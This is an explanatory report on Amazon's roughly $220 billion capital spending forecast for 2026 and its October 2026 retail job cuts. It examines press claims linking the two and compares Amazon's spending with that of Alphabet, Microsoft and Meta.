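# Amazon's $220 billion capital spending plan and its corporate layoffs in 2026

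## What was reported in October 2026

In 2026 Amazon, the American online retailer that also rents out computing power through Amazon Web Services (AWS), planned to spend about $220 billion on capital projects, mostly data centres and chips for AI and cloud computing. It also cut office staff in several rounds that year. In October some news outlets put the two facts into one headline, and commentators have used them to claim that the job cuts pay for the spending and that AI has replaced the people who lost their jobs.

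### The cuts in the Stores division

On Wednesday 7 October 2026, the last day of its two-day autumn sale, Prime Big Deal Days, Amazon confirmed that it had cut jobs. Most were in Stores, the division that runs its online retail business. Business Insider broke the news, and Reuters followed with a story that Deccan Chronicle carried as *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026). The Reuters story draws partly on posts from Amazon's internal Slack channels that affected employees had passed to reporters. The posts suggested that the cuts affected customer service and selling partner services, the teams that deal with outside merchants who sell on Amazon's site. The people dismissed worked in the US, India and the UK.

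Amazon said only that it had cut a small number of jobs. The widely reported figure of fewer than 1,000 white-collar workers came from one person familiar with the matter, who spoke to Reuters. A Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *亚马逊零售部门裁员数百人，发言人回应称做出了艰难决定* (2026), adds that people who spoke to Business Insider gave the same upper limit. This offers some corroboration, though Reuters and Business Insider may have had the same source.

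An Amazon spokesperson wrote that the company had "adjusted parts of our Stores business" because it believed the new structure would "better enable us to deliver on our priorities". In the same short statement, the spokesperson described a difficult decision and promised support for those affected. The wording was almost identical to a statement Amazon gave GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, in January 2025 when it cut roughly 200 jobs in its North America Stores team, including the phrase "difficult decision to eliminate a small number of roles". The October statement is stock wording that mentions neither AI nor the capital budget, so it is poor evidence for or against any explanation of why Amazon cut these particular jobs.

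Four weeks later, a firmer number became available for Washington, the state where Amazon has its headquarters. Washington requires companies to notify the state when they lay off 50 or more people there, and Amazon had filed nothing in the first days after the announcement. On 3 November a notice covering about 95 jobs became public. Bishop (2026), in *Filing*, reported that Amazon had confirmed these were part of the October cuts and not a new round. According to The Daily Chronicle's *More Amazon layoffs in Washington state, as 95 workers are cut* (2026), which carries a Seattle Times story, 67 of the workers were in Seattle offices, and the jobs included software engineers, product managers and support staff in the retail business, as well as some warehouse management roles. If the total for the October cuts was below 1,000, Washington accounted for more than 9 per cent of it.

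### Where the $220 billion came from

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave investors the $220 billion figure on the company's second-quarter earnings call on 30 July 2026, ten weeks before the October layoffs. Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, reported that it replaced an earlier estimate of $200 billion and that Jassy attributed the increase to the higher cost of memory. The figure is Amazon's own forecast for all of 2026, and three of the year's four quarters had ended when the layoffs came.

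The morning after Amazon confirmed the layoffs, the Indian newspaper *Free Press Journal* combined them with the spending plan in one headline, "Amazon Cuts Nearly 1,000 Jobs In India, US ...". The article credits Reuters for the layoff news and covers the budget under a separate sub-heading. It links the two in a single sentence, which describes the restructuring as coming "despite" Amazon's plans to invest more in AI infrastructure. It cites no document or Amazon official connecting the decisions.

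Journalists had been pairing Amazon's layoffs with its spending for at least a year. On 28 October 2025, when Amazon announced a much larger round of cuts, the headline of Michigan Public's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025) ended with "as it spends big on AI". In June 2026, *Amazon Lays Off 30,000 Employees In 8 Months* (Ziyauddin, 2026) used the same construction with the budget at the time, $200 billion. The Indian paper, Free Press Journal, used it in July in *Amazon Lays Off Employees In AGI Division Even As AI Spending Surges*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the employees laid off that time worked on AI models. Journalists have therefore used the same phrasing for retail staff and AI developers, with whatever budget figure was current. Its return in October reflects a habit of coverage more than any new finding about the link between the spending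 and the layoffs.

### How the figures shifted

"Fewer than 1,000" could mean 400 or 990, while "nearly 1,000" means the total was just under 1,000, and the person who spoke to Reuters is not on record as saying that. The Free Press Journal nevertheless attributed "nearly 1,000" to Reuters. At Fox Business, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*, used "nearly 1,000" in the headline and "fewer than 1,000" in the summary on the same page. The News International's *Amazon announces 1,000 corporate job cuts, primarily targeting retail division* (2026) dropped the qualifier from its headline but opened the article with "fewer than 1,000". Outlets in Amazon's home city were more careful. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, and KIRO 7's *Amazon layoffs hit hundreds in retail; Seattle impact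 unclear* (2026) both kept to "hundreds".

The error in the job count is a few hundred people at most. The error about the budget matters more for the argument about cause. The Free Press Journal headline called Jassy's $220 billion an "AI investment", but that figure is the capital spending of the entire company. The body of the article is more accurate. It describes data centres, semiconductors and other infrastructure for AI and cloud computing, with most of the money going to AWS. But AWS customers also rent its machines to run ordinary websites and databases, and some of the money may go to other parts of Amazon. Jassy attributed the last $20 billion to higher memory prices, so the rise from $200 billion to $220 billion does not by itself show that Amazon had decided to build more.

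### Wages, data centres and cash

Companies account for salaries and data centres differently, and the claim that salary savings pay for data centres depends on that difference.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as the data centres that Amazon builds and the servers inside them. A company charges an operating expense, such as the salary of a customer-service manager in Stores, against profit in the period when it arises. Capex reduces profit later, through depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. For example, if Amazon bought $10 billion of servers and expected to use them for five years, depreciation would reduce its profit by about $2 billion in each of those years, although it might have paid all the cash in the first. When Amazon cuts a job, the saving shows up in profit as soon as it has paid the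 severance.

Operating cash flow is the cash a company generates from running its business. For Amazon, that is roughly what shoppers, advertisers and AWS customers pay, minus what the company pays suppliers and staff. Free cash flow is what remains after net purchases of property and equipment. Gerut puts Amazon's free cash flow at minus $7.6 billion for the twelve months ending with the second quarter of 2026, down from $18.2 billion a year earlier. Purchases of property and equipment grew by $66.1 billion over the same interval, but free cash flow fell by only $25.8 billion, so operating cash flow must have risen by about $40 billion. Amazon's business was generating far more cash than a year earlier, but the company was spending slightly more than it generated on property and equipment.

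In that second quarter, AWS brought in about a fifth of Amazon's revenue ($42.2 billion of $200.6 billion) but about three fifths of its operating income ($16.6 billion of $27.5 billion). AWS is also why analysts count Amazon among the hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale. The others are Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet.

Amazon's "corporate employees" are its office workers, as distinct from the much larger number of people in warehouses and delivery. Fortune (2025) put the corporate staff at about 350,000 in October 2025, out of a total workforce of roughly 1.56 million. The October 2026 cuts came to less than 0.3 per cent of that corporate figure. Michigan Public described the 14,000 corporate jobs that Amazon cut in October 2025 as about 4 per cent of its workforce, but they were 4 per cent of the corporate staff and a little under 1 per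 cent of all Amazon employees.

### What "as" and "despite" can mean

When a headline joins layoffs to a budget with "as", "while" or "despite", readers can interpret the connection in three ways.

The most modest reading is that one company did both things in the same period, which nobody disputes. The word "despite" implies that this is surprising, because a company with $220 billion to spend could afford to keep a few hundred people in retail. The surprise depends on treating Amazon as if it had a single budget and a single set of needs. In October the cuts fell mainly in Stores, while most of the capital budget was going to AWS, and one division can cut staff for its own reasons while another expands. Amazon was also hiring. The Free Press Journal article relays a Business Insider report that Amazon recruiters had been approaching former employees, including some the company had laid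 off, about openings in AI, machine learning and cloud computing.

A stronger reading is that the cuts fund the spending. A Chinese article from 8 October, 凤凰网's *巨头大换血！亚马逊不到一年裁员超3万* (2026), ends its headline with the claim that all the money saved is going into AI. The article gives no estimate of the saving. As support, it cites Amazon's investment in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of up to $25 billion announced in April 2026 on top of an earlier $8 billion. That stake is a financial investment rather than capex, so even if the layoffs had paid for it, that would not show that they funded the $220 billion plan. Testing the funding claim requires the size of the payroll saving, the size of the capital spending, and some idea of whether Amazon lacked other ways to pay. A weaker claim is that the cuts do not finance the data centres but do protect reported profit as depreciation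 rises, which could be true even if the saving is tiny compared with the budget.

The replacement reading holds that AI now does the work of the dismissed employees, or enough of it that Amazon needs fewer of them. People often confuse this with the funding claim because both mention AI, but the two are independent. Amazon could automate part of its customer service without building any data centres, or build them for AWS customers without automating anything in Stores. The size of the capital budget is therefore no evidence of replacement. Evidence would have to show whether the employees' tasks still exist and who or what performs them now, and the October reports contain no such information. They do show that customer-service staff and software engineers were among those laid off. AI tools are an obvious possible cause in those occupations, but job titles alone can't establish it. Most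 of the stories that gave a reason for the layoffs quoted Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, who had just spoken on Fox News about overhiring during the pandemic.

Amazon's message to staff about the October 2025 cuts has helped to blur two explanations for its layoffs. The message said that in 2026 Amazon expected to keep hiring in "key strategic areas" while looking for more places to remove layers of management and gain efficiency. People who already believe that Amazon is cutting payroll to fund data centres can read the mention of strategic areas as support. The message then explained why a company that was performing well would reduce roles by describing AI as "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet", which people who believe that software is taking over office work can read as support for their view.

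## What the $220 billion covers

On the July earnings call, Jassy forecast that Amazon would spend "approximately" $220 billion in "cash CapEx" in calendar 2026, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Amazon's first forecast for the year, published in February, was about $200 billion. Amazon described that money as spending "across Amazon" and named AI, chips, robotics and low Earth orbit satellites as the opportunities behind it.

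In Amazon's accounts, cash capex is the cash paid for property and equipment during a period, minus proceeds from selling such property and from incentives. Amazon (2026) reported purchases of $54.2 billion and proceeds of $1.1 billion in its second-quarter results. Brian Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, gave the difference, $53.1 billion, as the quarter's cash capex on the earnings call.

Because the measure counts cash, it leaves out equipment that Amazon has received but not yet paid for. Amazon's unpaid bills for property and equipment grew by $20.6 billion in the first half of 2026. The measure also leaves out $2.1 billion of property that Amazon took on through finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Adding both to the half-year's cash capex of $96.3 billion brings the total property and equipment Amazon took on to roughly $119 billion.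 When a company's building speeds up, its cash capex tends to lag behind what it is adding.

### The split between AWS and the rest

Jassy said in July that the majority of the original $200 billion would support "AI and AWS". He did not give a percentage or separate AI from the rest of AWS. Amazon's quarterly results don't give these figures either. They break down sales, operating expenses and operating income by segment (North America, International and AWS), but show purchases of property and equipment only for the company as a whole.

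The annual report does contain a breakdown. Amazon's *SEGMENT INFORMATION*, a note in its accounts for 2025, lists what each segment added to its property and equipment that year:

| Segment | Net additions in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $96.5 billion | 68% |
| North America | $35.9 billion | 25% |
| International | $7.6 billion | 5% |
| Corporate | $2.3 billion | 2% |
| Total | $142.4 billion | 100% |

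If AWS took the same share of the $220 billion as it did of additions in 2025, it would receive about $149 billion and the rest of Amazon about $71 billion. This is a rough estimate, because the 2025 table includes leased equipment and equipment not yet paid for, which cash capex excludes. AWS's share of additions has also been rising, from 51 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024, and would exceed 68 per cent in 2026 if that trend continued.

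Amazon's data-centre spending in 2025 was larger than the AWS figure, because the company allocates computing equipment among its segments according to which of them uses it. When the retail website runs on a server, part of that server's cost appears under North America or International, even if the machine stands in the same building as those AWS rents to customers. Some of the $43.5 billion that the two retail segments added in 2025 was therefore computing equipment.

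Even less information is available about the smaller items. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, but Jassy and Olsavsky gave no dollar amount for any of them in July. Any precise figure for Amazon's 2026 spending on AI is an estimate.

### What Amazon buys, and how long it lasts

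On the July call, Jassy divided the AWS investment into two parts: the data centres, and the servers and networking equipment inside them. The two parts differ in when Amazon pays for them and how long they last.

A data centre needs land, a building, substations, backup generators and cooling before it can run servers. According to Jassy, Amazon starts spending on a data centre about two years before it can install servers and begin charging customers. Some of the 2026 money is therefore going into buildings that will earn nothing until 2027 or 2028. Amazon expects to use the buildings for more than 30 years.

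The electrical equipment Amazon buys for its sites counts as capital spending, but the electricity is an operating expense, even though Amazon signs long contracts to secure it. The terms of some of those contracts require Amazon to revalue them every quarter, and in the second quarter the revaluation lowered its operating expenses by about $600 million.

Servers and networking equipment have a much shorter cycle. Amazon typically buys them a few months before using them and expects them to last at least five or six years. On those assumptions, one building should house five or six generations of servers. Jassy said that the equipment earns back its cost in a little under three years on average, and that customers sign up for most new AI capacity for at least five years. The equipment's assumed life is a judgement, and a change to that estimate added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025,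 mainly at AWS, according to Amazon's *NOTES TO CONSOLIDATED FINANCIAL STATEMENTS*.

Each server contains a general-purpose processor, memory chips that hold the data the processor is using, and usually some storage. AI servers also contain accelerators, chips that do the many parallel calculations AI models need. Amazon buys accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, as Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* (2026) reported, and also designs its own, called Trainium. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which comes to roughly 6,200 a day.

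Graviton, Amazon's other main chip, is a general-purpose processor used by 98 per cent of the 1,000 largest customers of EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers. Amazon's spending on Trainium and Graviton chips for its own data centres is capex, as it would be for Nvidia chips. Amazon also reports that its chips business has an annual revenue run rate (the latest pace of sales projected over a full year) of more than $25 billion. That is income from customers, so it is not part of the $220 billion. In July Jassy said there was a real chance that Amazon would sell Trainium to other companies for use outside its cloud. Chips made for sale would count as inventory, not capex.

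The difference in timing affects how much of the plan Amazon could still cancel. "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital," Jassy said of the servers. Amazon has much less freedom to cut spending on data centres, because it has been paying for the building for two years by the time it knows what customers want. When a Morgan Stanley analyst asked in July whether spending on long-lived data centres could slow in 2027, Jassy replied that customers had already reserved most of the capacity due that year and quite a bit of it for 2028.

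### Is it all "AI infrastructure"?

Amazon (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that net purchases of property and equipment over the previous twelve months were $94.8 billion higher than in the twelve months before, and that the increase "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence". Fierce Network called the $220 billion Amazon's "AI infrastructure bill", and many headlines use similar wording. The label is right about the direction of the spending, but the $220 billion is a forecast of the total, not just the increase, and the label fits some items in the total better than others.

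A general-purpose server with a Graviton processor counts as capital spending, but whether it counts as AI spending depends on how the customer uses it. A bank might use it to run an ordinary database. An AI company might use it for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, or to run the tools that an AI agent calls on. Jassy said that most of this work runs on ordinary processors, which is why growth in AI also increases demand for what Amazon calls its "core" services. Amazon can therefore defend calling some ordinary servers AI investment, though it would be just as fair to call them plain cloud computing.

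In July Amazon put the annual revenue run rate of AWS's AI business at more than $25 billion, about 15 per cent of the $169 billion for AWS as a whole. AI's share of new spending must be far higher if AI accounts for most of the increase in purchases. But the older business still brings in most of AWS's revenue, and Amazon has to keep buying machines for it too.

Warehouse robots also count as capital spending. Amazon expected to more than double its fleet of robotic arms in 2026, and staff can now use ordinary spoken language to direct Proteus, a robot that moves loads of up to 1,300 pounds. Proteus uses AI, but Amazon buys it to move goods, and AWS customers can't rent it to train models. Calling it AI infrastructure stretches the term to cover any machine with AI software.

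The $220 billion also pays for satellites, according to D'Innocenzio. Amazon Leo, the company's satellite internet network, had nearly 400 satellites in orbit by July, enough to start an initial service this year. Some of the internet traffic they carry will no doubt be AI traffic, but that doesn't make the satellites AI spending.

The $220 billion also excludes two items that may be entirely related to AI. When Amazon rents a data centre under an ordinary operating lease, the rent is an operating expense, and only the machines that Amazon buys and installs there count as capex. Amazon acquired the use of $13.9 billion of assets under operating leases in the first half of 2026, including any warehouses, shops and offices. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is not capex either. It falls under acquisitions and similar investments in the cash-flow statement, which totalled $39.8 billion in the same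 six months. To calculate Amazon's total spending on AI, a reader would have to add items like these to the capital budget and remove those unrelated to AI.

People outside Amazon can therefore say little more than that most of the money is for AWS, and much of that is for AI. Headlines that call the full $220 billion AI spending exaggerate, though the description is probably close to right for most of the money.

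### Why $200 billion became $220 billion

In July, Jassy blamed more expensive memory for the higher forecast and did not announce any additional data centres. When a Bank of America analyst asked about capacity, he said Amazon was still on pace to have twice as much power capacity by the end of 2027 as it had in 2025, a target it had announced several quarters earlier. If the target has stayed the same while the spending forecast has risen by a tenth, Amazon is paying more for roughly the same expansion.

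Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) wrote in *Amazon postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global, that management had attributed the higher spending primarily to continued investment in AI infrastructure, including data centres, servers and networking equipment. The earnings call transcript supports this as an explanation of Amazon's total spending, but not of the extra $20 billion, for which Jassy named only memory as a cause. The transcript is the better evidence on this point because the S&P analysis draws on computer-generated summaries of the call.

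Nobody outside Amazon can check whether higher memory prices account for the whole $20 billion increase, because the company does not publish what it spends on memory. The increase is large for one type of component. Amazon had spent $96.3 billion by the end of June, which left $103.7 billion for the second half of the year under the old forecast and $123.7 billion under the new one. If Amazon had not yet paid any of the extra cost by then, higher memory prices would have to raise its second-half spending by 19 per cent to explain the whole increase. Some of the increase could also be for additional equipment. Amazon could buy more servers in 2026, or more expensive ones, without changing its power target, which measures how much electricity the data centres can draw by the end of 2027.

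Even so, higher prices probably account for most of the increase. Jassy spent much of the call telling investors that demand was outrunning capacity, and that even $220 billion would not buy enough to meet it in 2026. Extra building would have supported that argument better than higher costs, so he had little reason to blame costs if the real cause was expansion.

Amazon can't pass all of the increase on to its customers. When another analyst asked how AWS pricing dealt with supply-chain inflation, Jassy replied that customers with existing contracts would keep their agreed prices for the full term. Only new contracts can reflect the current cost of memory, hard drives and solid-state drives.

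Investors had expected part of the rise. Before the July results, analysts' average forecast for Amazon's 2026 capital spending was $206.1 billion, according to Sapariya and colleagues. That was already above the company's own figure.

### The year by quarter

Spending has accelerated through the year. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives cash capex of $43.2 billion for the first quarter, and Olsavsky reported $53.1 billion for the second. His third-quarter figure was $75.9 billion (陆, 2026, *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*), 43 per cent more than in the second quarter.

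Some reports put third-quarter spending at $77.3 billion, which is the gross figure, before Amazon subtracts what it received from sales and incentives. For the second quarter, Sapariya and colleagues also used the gross figure, $54.2 billion, while Olsavsky used the net figure, $53.1 billion. Both are correct, but the $220 billion forecast is net, so only net spending is comparable to it.

| 2026 | Gross purchases | Sales and incentives | Cash capex (net) |
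|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $44.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $43.2 billion |
| Second quarter | $54.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $53.1 billion |
| Third quarter | $77.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $75.9 billion |
| Nine months | $175.7 billion | $3.5 billion | $172.2 billion |
| Fourth quarter, implied by the forecast | | | about $48 billion |

The last row shows an odd drop in spending. On 29 October, with $172.2 billion already spent, Amazon left its forecast for the year at about $220 billion. That leaves about $48 billion for the final quarter, 37 per cent less than in the third. This would still be about a quarter more than Amazon spent in the last three months of 2025, but it would abruptly end a steep climb. 陆 reported that Olsavsky repeated the $220 billion forecast and said that spending would rise significantly in 2027. Neither that account of the call nor D'Innocenzio's explains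 the drop.

Rounding can explain only a little of the implied fourth-quarter drop. Even if "about $220 billion" meant $225 billion, fourth-quarter spending would be $53 billion, still 30 per cent below the third quarter. The timing of payments is a more likely explanation. Amazon's unpaid bills for equipment grew by $10.7 billion in the second quarter alone. If it paid many of them between July and September, third-quarter spending would look unusually high, and fourth-quarter spending could be lower without any slowdown in building. The first-half accounts make this plausible but don't prove it.

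Amazon may also spend more than $220 billion. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, the total for 2026 will be $248 billion. The forecast is worth taking seriously because Amazon confirmed it four weeks into the quarter, when it should have had a good view of its orders for the rest of the year. But Amazon has already changed the forecast once in 2026, and the figure remains an estimate until the company reports its full-year results.

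### The forecast for 2027

Amazon has not given a figure for its 2027 capital spending, saying only that it will be significantly higher than in 2026. Matching $220 billion would require an average of $55 billion a quarter, more than the $48 billion the forecast leaves for the last quarter of 2026. If spending does fall to that level, it will have to rise again soon afterwards. Four quarters at the pace of July to September 2026 would total about $304 billion, though a single heavy quarter is a poor basis for predicting a year.

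Jassy justifies spending more by pointing to demand. He said in July that he expected AWS to be short of capacity in 2027 as well, and in the third-quarter results he projected that its revenue would grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. If memory stays expensive, some of the increase in spending in 2027 will pay for higher prices, as some of the rise from $200 billion to $220 billion did, and spending will grow faster than computing power.

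## How the figure compares with earlier years and with other hyperscalers

Before 2025, Amazon had never spent $100 billion on property and equipment in a year. It reported cash capex of $128.3 billion for 2025 in its fourth-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). Spending $220 billion in 2026 would be a 71 per cent increase. That increase, about $92 billion, is more than Amazon spent in all of 2024.

Amazon's annual accounts give the same measure for earlier years:

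| Year | Cash capex | Change | Share of sales | Share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $12.7 billion | | 5% | 33% |
| 2020 | $35.0 billion | +176% | 9% | 53% |
| 2021 | $55.4 billion | +58% | 12% | 120% |
| 2022 | $58.3 billion | +5% | 11% | 125% |
| 2023 | $48.1 billion | −17% | 8% | 57% |
| 2024 | $77.7 billion | +61% | 12% | 67% |
| 2025 | $128.3 billion | +65% | 18% | 92% |
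| 2026 (forecast) | about $220 billion | +71% | about 27% | |

The 2026 share of sales is based on estimated sales of about $822 billion, the sum of Amazon's reported sales for the second and third quarters and the midpoints of its forecasts for the first and fourth.

### The warehouse boom and the AI boom

Amazon's capex more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2021. Online orders surged during the pandemic, and Amazon roughly doubled its warehouse network in about two years. In 2021 its two retail segments accounted for about two thirds of the property and equipment it added, and AWS for about 30 per cent. By 2025 AWS's share had risen to 68 per cent.

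The warehouse boom ended when orders grew more slowly than Amazon had planned for, and in 2022 the company began to close, cancel or delay sites. Spending on computing equipment kept total capex from falling until 2023, when it dropped by only about $10 billion. Amazon has misjudged demand on a large scale within the past five years, which is a reason for caution about Jassy's confidence that customers will fill the new data centres.

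The warehouse precedent has limits. Unlike shoppers, AWS customers sign contracts years ahead. But a server has a useful life of only five or six years, while a half-empty warehouse can wait a few years for orders to catch up. If AI demand fell short, Amazon could stop buying servers faster than it stopped building warehouses, but the servers it already owned would lose their value sooner than warehouses do.

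In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's capex was 125 per cent of its operating cash flow, the same proportion as in 2022. Operating cash flow had fallen by 30 per cent in 2021 and barely recovered in 2022. In the latest twelve months, by contrast, it rose by 29 per cent, to $168.3 billion, but capex rose much faster.

### What the other companies plan to spend

Alphabet's planned spending is closest to Amazon's. It raised its 2026 forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion in July (S&P Global, 2026) and kept it there in late October (凤凰网, *Alphabet财报*, 2026). Its spending has grown faster than Amazon's, from $52.5 billion in 2024 to a forecast $91 billion to $93 billion for 2025 (Reuters, *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand*, 2025). If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026, that will be almost four times its 2024 figure, compared with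 2.8 times for Amazon if it spends $220 billion.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors on 28 October that the company would spend about $170 billion in calendar 2026, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A week earlier, Meta had raised the lower end of its range from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the upper end at $145 billion, as Xinhua reported in *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

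| Company | Forecast for January to December 2026 | Treatment of leases |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | Excludes leases |
| Alphabet | $195 billion to $205 billion | Counts purchases of property and equipment |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Adds the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion | Adds the principal it repays on finance leases |

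Amazon would still spend the most if Alphabet reached the top of its range. All four forecasts cover the same twelve months, but Microsoft's is easy to confuse with the figure for its financial year, which runs from July to June. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* puts Microsoft's capex for fiscal 2026 at more than $145 billion, but half of that year fell in calendar 2025. Amazon spent $169 billion over the same July-to-June period, which makes for a fairer comparison.

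### Microsoft's shrinking forecast

Microsoft had expected to spend $190 billion in calendar 2026, but cut that figure to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. The cuts don't necessarily mean that Microsoft wanted less computing power.

The July change came from Microsoft's decision to assume, for accounting purposes, that its data centres and offices would last 25 years instead of 15. A lease can count as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 per cent of a 25-year one, so under the new assumption it will usually count as an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capex. This removed about $15 billion from the forecast, although Microsoft would still occupy the buildings and pay the rent. Microsoft (2026) told investors that its investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged, and CFO Dive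 described them as largely intact.

The October cut reflected late deliveries. Hood said some computing capacity from outside suppliers would arrive in the first half of 2027 instead of 2026. She also said customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply.

Microsoft includes finance leases in its capex, which makes its total look larger beside Amazon's. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion, including $7.4 billion of finance leases, while it paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. In the second quarter, its capex was $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, and its cash payments were $35.8 billion. Across the two quarters, cash payments were 87 per cent of reported capex. If that proportion held all year, Microsoft's cash spending in 2026 would be about $148 billion, and Amazon's lead would be about $72 billion instead of $50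 billion.

Microsoft counts finance leases as capex. Including them would barely change Amazon's figure, because Amazon took on only $2.9 billion of property through finance leases in 2025. Its operating leases, which neither company counts as capex, were much larger, at $19.9 billion.

### Who spends most on data centres?

If Amazon divided its $220 billion as it did its capital spending in 2025, only about $149 billion would go to AWS, and most of the rest would go to its retail business. Alphabet has no comparable retail network, and S&P Global describes its building programme as data centres, networking and AI chips, including TPUs, which Google designs itself. Amazon would have to spend 91 per cent of its budget on data centres to match the middle of Alphabet's range on those alone.

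The $149 billion probably understates Amazon's data-centre spending, but Alphabet also spends some of its budget on offices and other property. On the available figures, Alphabet is more likely than Amazon to be the biggest builder of data centres in 2026, even though Amazon's total capex is higher.

Alphabet may soon overtake Amazon in total capex as well. To meet its 2026 forecast, it must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Amazon's forecast leaves about $48 billion for that quarter, at least $15 billion less than Alphabet's. 凤凰网 reported that Alphabet expects its spending to exceed $300 billion in 2027, a year for which Amazon has given no figure.

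These forecasts may be too high or too low. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet's third-quarter capex was a record $51.4 billion. Capex would have to rise another 23 per cent in the fourth quarter to reach even the lower end of the company's annual range, and Microsoft's delays show how late deliveries can push spending into the following year.

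Amazon's last forecast for 2025 was slightly low. In October 2025 it expected to spend about $125 billion that year, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). It had already spent $89.9 billion, which left $35.1 billion for the final quarter, but it spent $38.5 billion. If Amazon exceeds its forecast for the last quarter of 2026 by the same proportion, the year's total will rise by about $5 billion.

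### Ranking by revenue and by cash flow

Amazon's sales are much larger than those of the other three companies, so its larger budget is not necessarily a larger share of sales. The table compares all four companies using figures for July to September 2026. For Microsoft, it uses cash paid instead of reported capex because cash paid is closer to Amazon's measure.

| July to September 2026 | Capex | Revenue | Capex as share of revenue | Operating cash flow | Capex as share of operating cash flow |
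|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | $201.9 billion | 38% | about $42.4 billion | 179% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $127.6 billion | 40% | $42.3 billion | 121% |
| Microsoft | $39.4 billion | $92.3 billion | 43% | $58.0 billion | 68% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $64.6 billion | 54% | $32.8 billion | 106% |

The operating cash flow figures for Alphabet and Meta are calculated by adding free cash flow to capex. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, which gives operating cash flow of $42.3 billion. Meta's was minus $2.1 billion, which gives $32.8 billion.

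Amazon's quarterly figure has to be calculated, because its headline results give operating cash flow only for twelve months at a time. The total was $161.4 billion for the twelve months to June, according to the second-quarter results from Amazon (2026), and $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September. Operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was therefore $6.9 billion higher than the $35.5 billion of a year earlier, or $42.4 billion.

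When capex is measured as a share of revenue, Amazon drops from first place to last. Meta ranks first and Microsoft second. Using Microsoft's reported capex would raise its share to 49 per cent but leave it in second place. Amazon's spending was unusually high in the third quarter, so its share for the whole of 2026 should be even lower, closer to 27 per cent.

That ranking makes Amazon look better than it should, however, because most of its revenue comes from retail, where it must spend much of what it receives on goods, warehouses and delivery. If AWS, its cloud business, took 68 per cent of Amazon's third-quarter capex, as it did of additions in 2025, Amazon invested about $52 billion in AWS that quarter, more than the $46.0 billion AWS earned in revenue.

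Amazon spends a far larger share of its operating cash flow on capital projects than any other hyperscaler. In the third quarter it turned 21 per cent of its revenue into operating cash, compared with 63 per cent at Microsoft, so if both companies spent the same share of revenue, Amazon would use three times as much of its operating cash flow.

The third-quarter figures exaggerate the gap, because Amazon's cash flow is seasonal. Amazon generated 39 per cent of its 2025 operating cash flow in the last three months of the year, which included the holiday shopping season. Over the twelve months to September 2026, its capex was 125 per cent of operating cash flow, only slightly above Alphabet's 121 per cent for the third quarter. Alphabet spent less in each of the two preceding quarters, so its twelve-month ratio was probably lower, which would leave Amazon with the highest ratio.

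Meta's position is less certain because it recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement in the third quarter. If it paid much of the settlement before the end of September, its operating cash flow was unusually low and its ratio unusually high.

Microsoft was the only one of the four to cover its purchases from operating cash flow, with $18.6 billion left over. Hood expected free cash flow to remain positive through June 2027, but said Microsoft would also raise outside money when the terms were attractive. Alphabet was already doing so, selling $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, according to Rijo. Meta plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment.

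### Why the industry totals differ

*Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) puts the expected combined 2026 capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion. The companies' latest forecasts support that, with a combined range of $720 billion to $740 billion. Using the estimate of Microsoft's cash spending instead of its forecast lowers the total to roughly $700 billion to $720 billion.

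Some press totals exceed $800 billion, but the four companies' own forecasts add up to at most $760 billion, even with Microsoft's abandoned estimate of $190 billion and the top of the other ranges. A higher total has to include something else, such as another company's spending or analysts' guesses that the four will spend more than they forecast. Two totals can therefore differ by $100 billion even if both use the same figure for Amazon.

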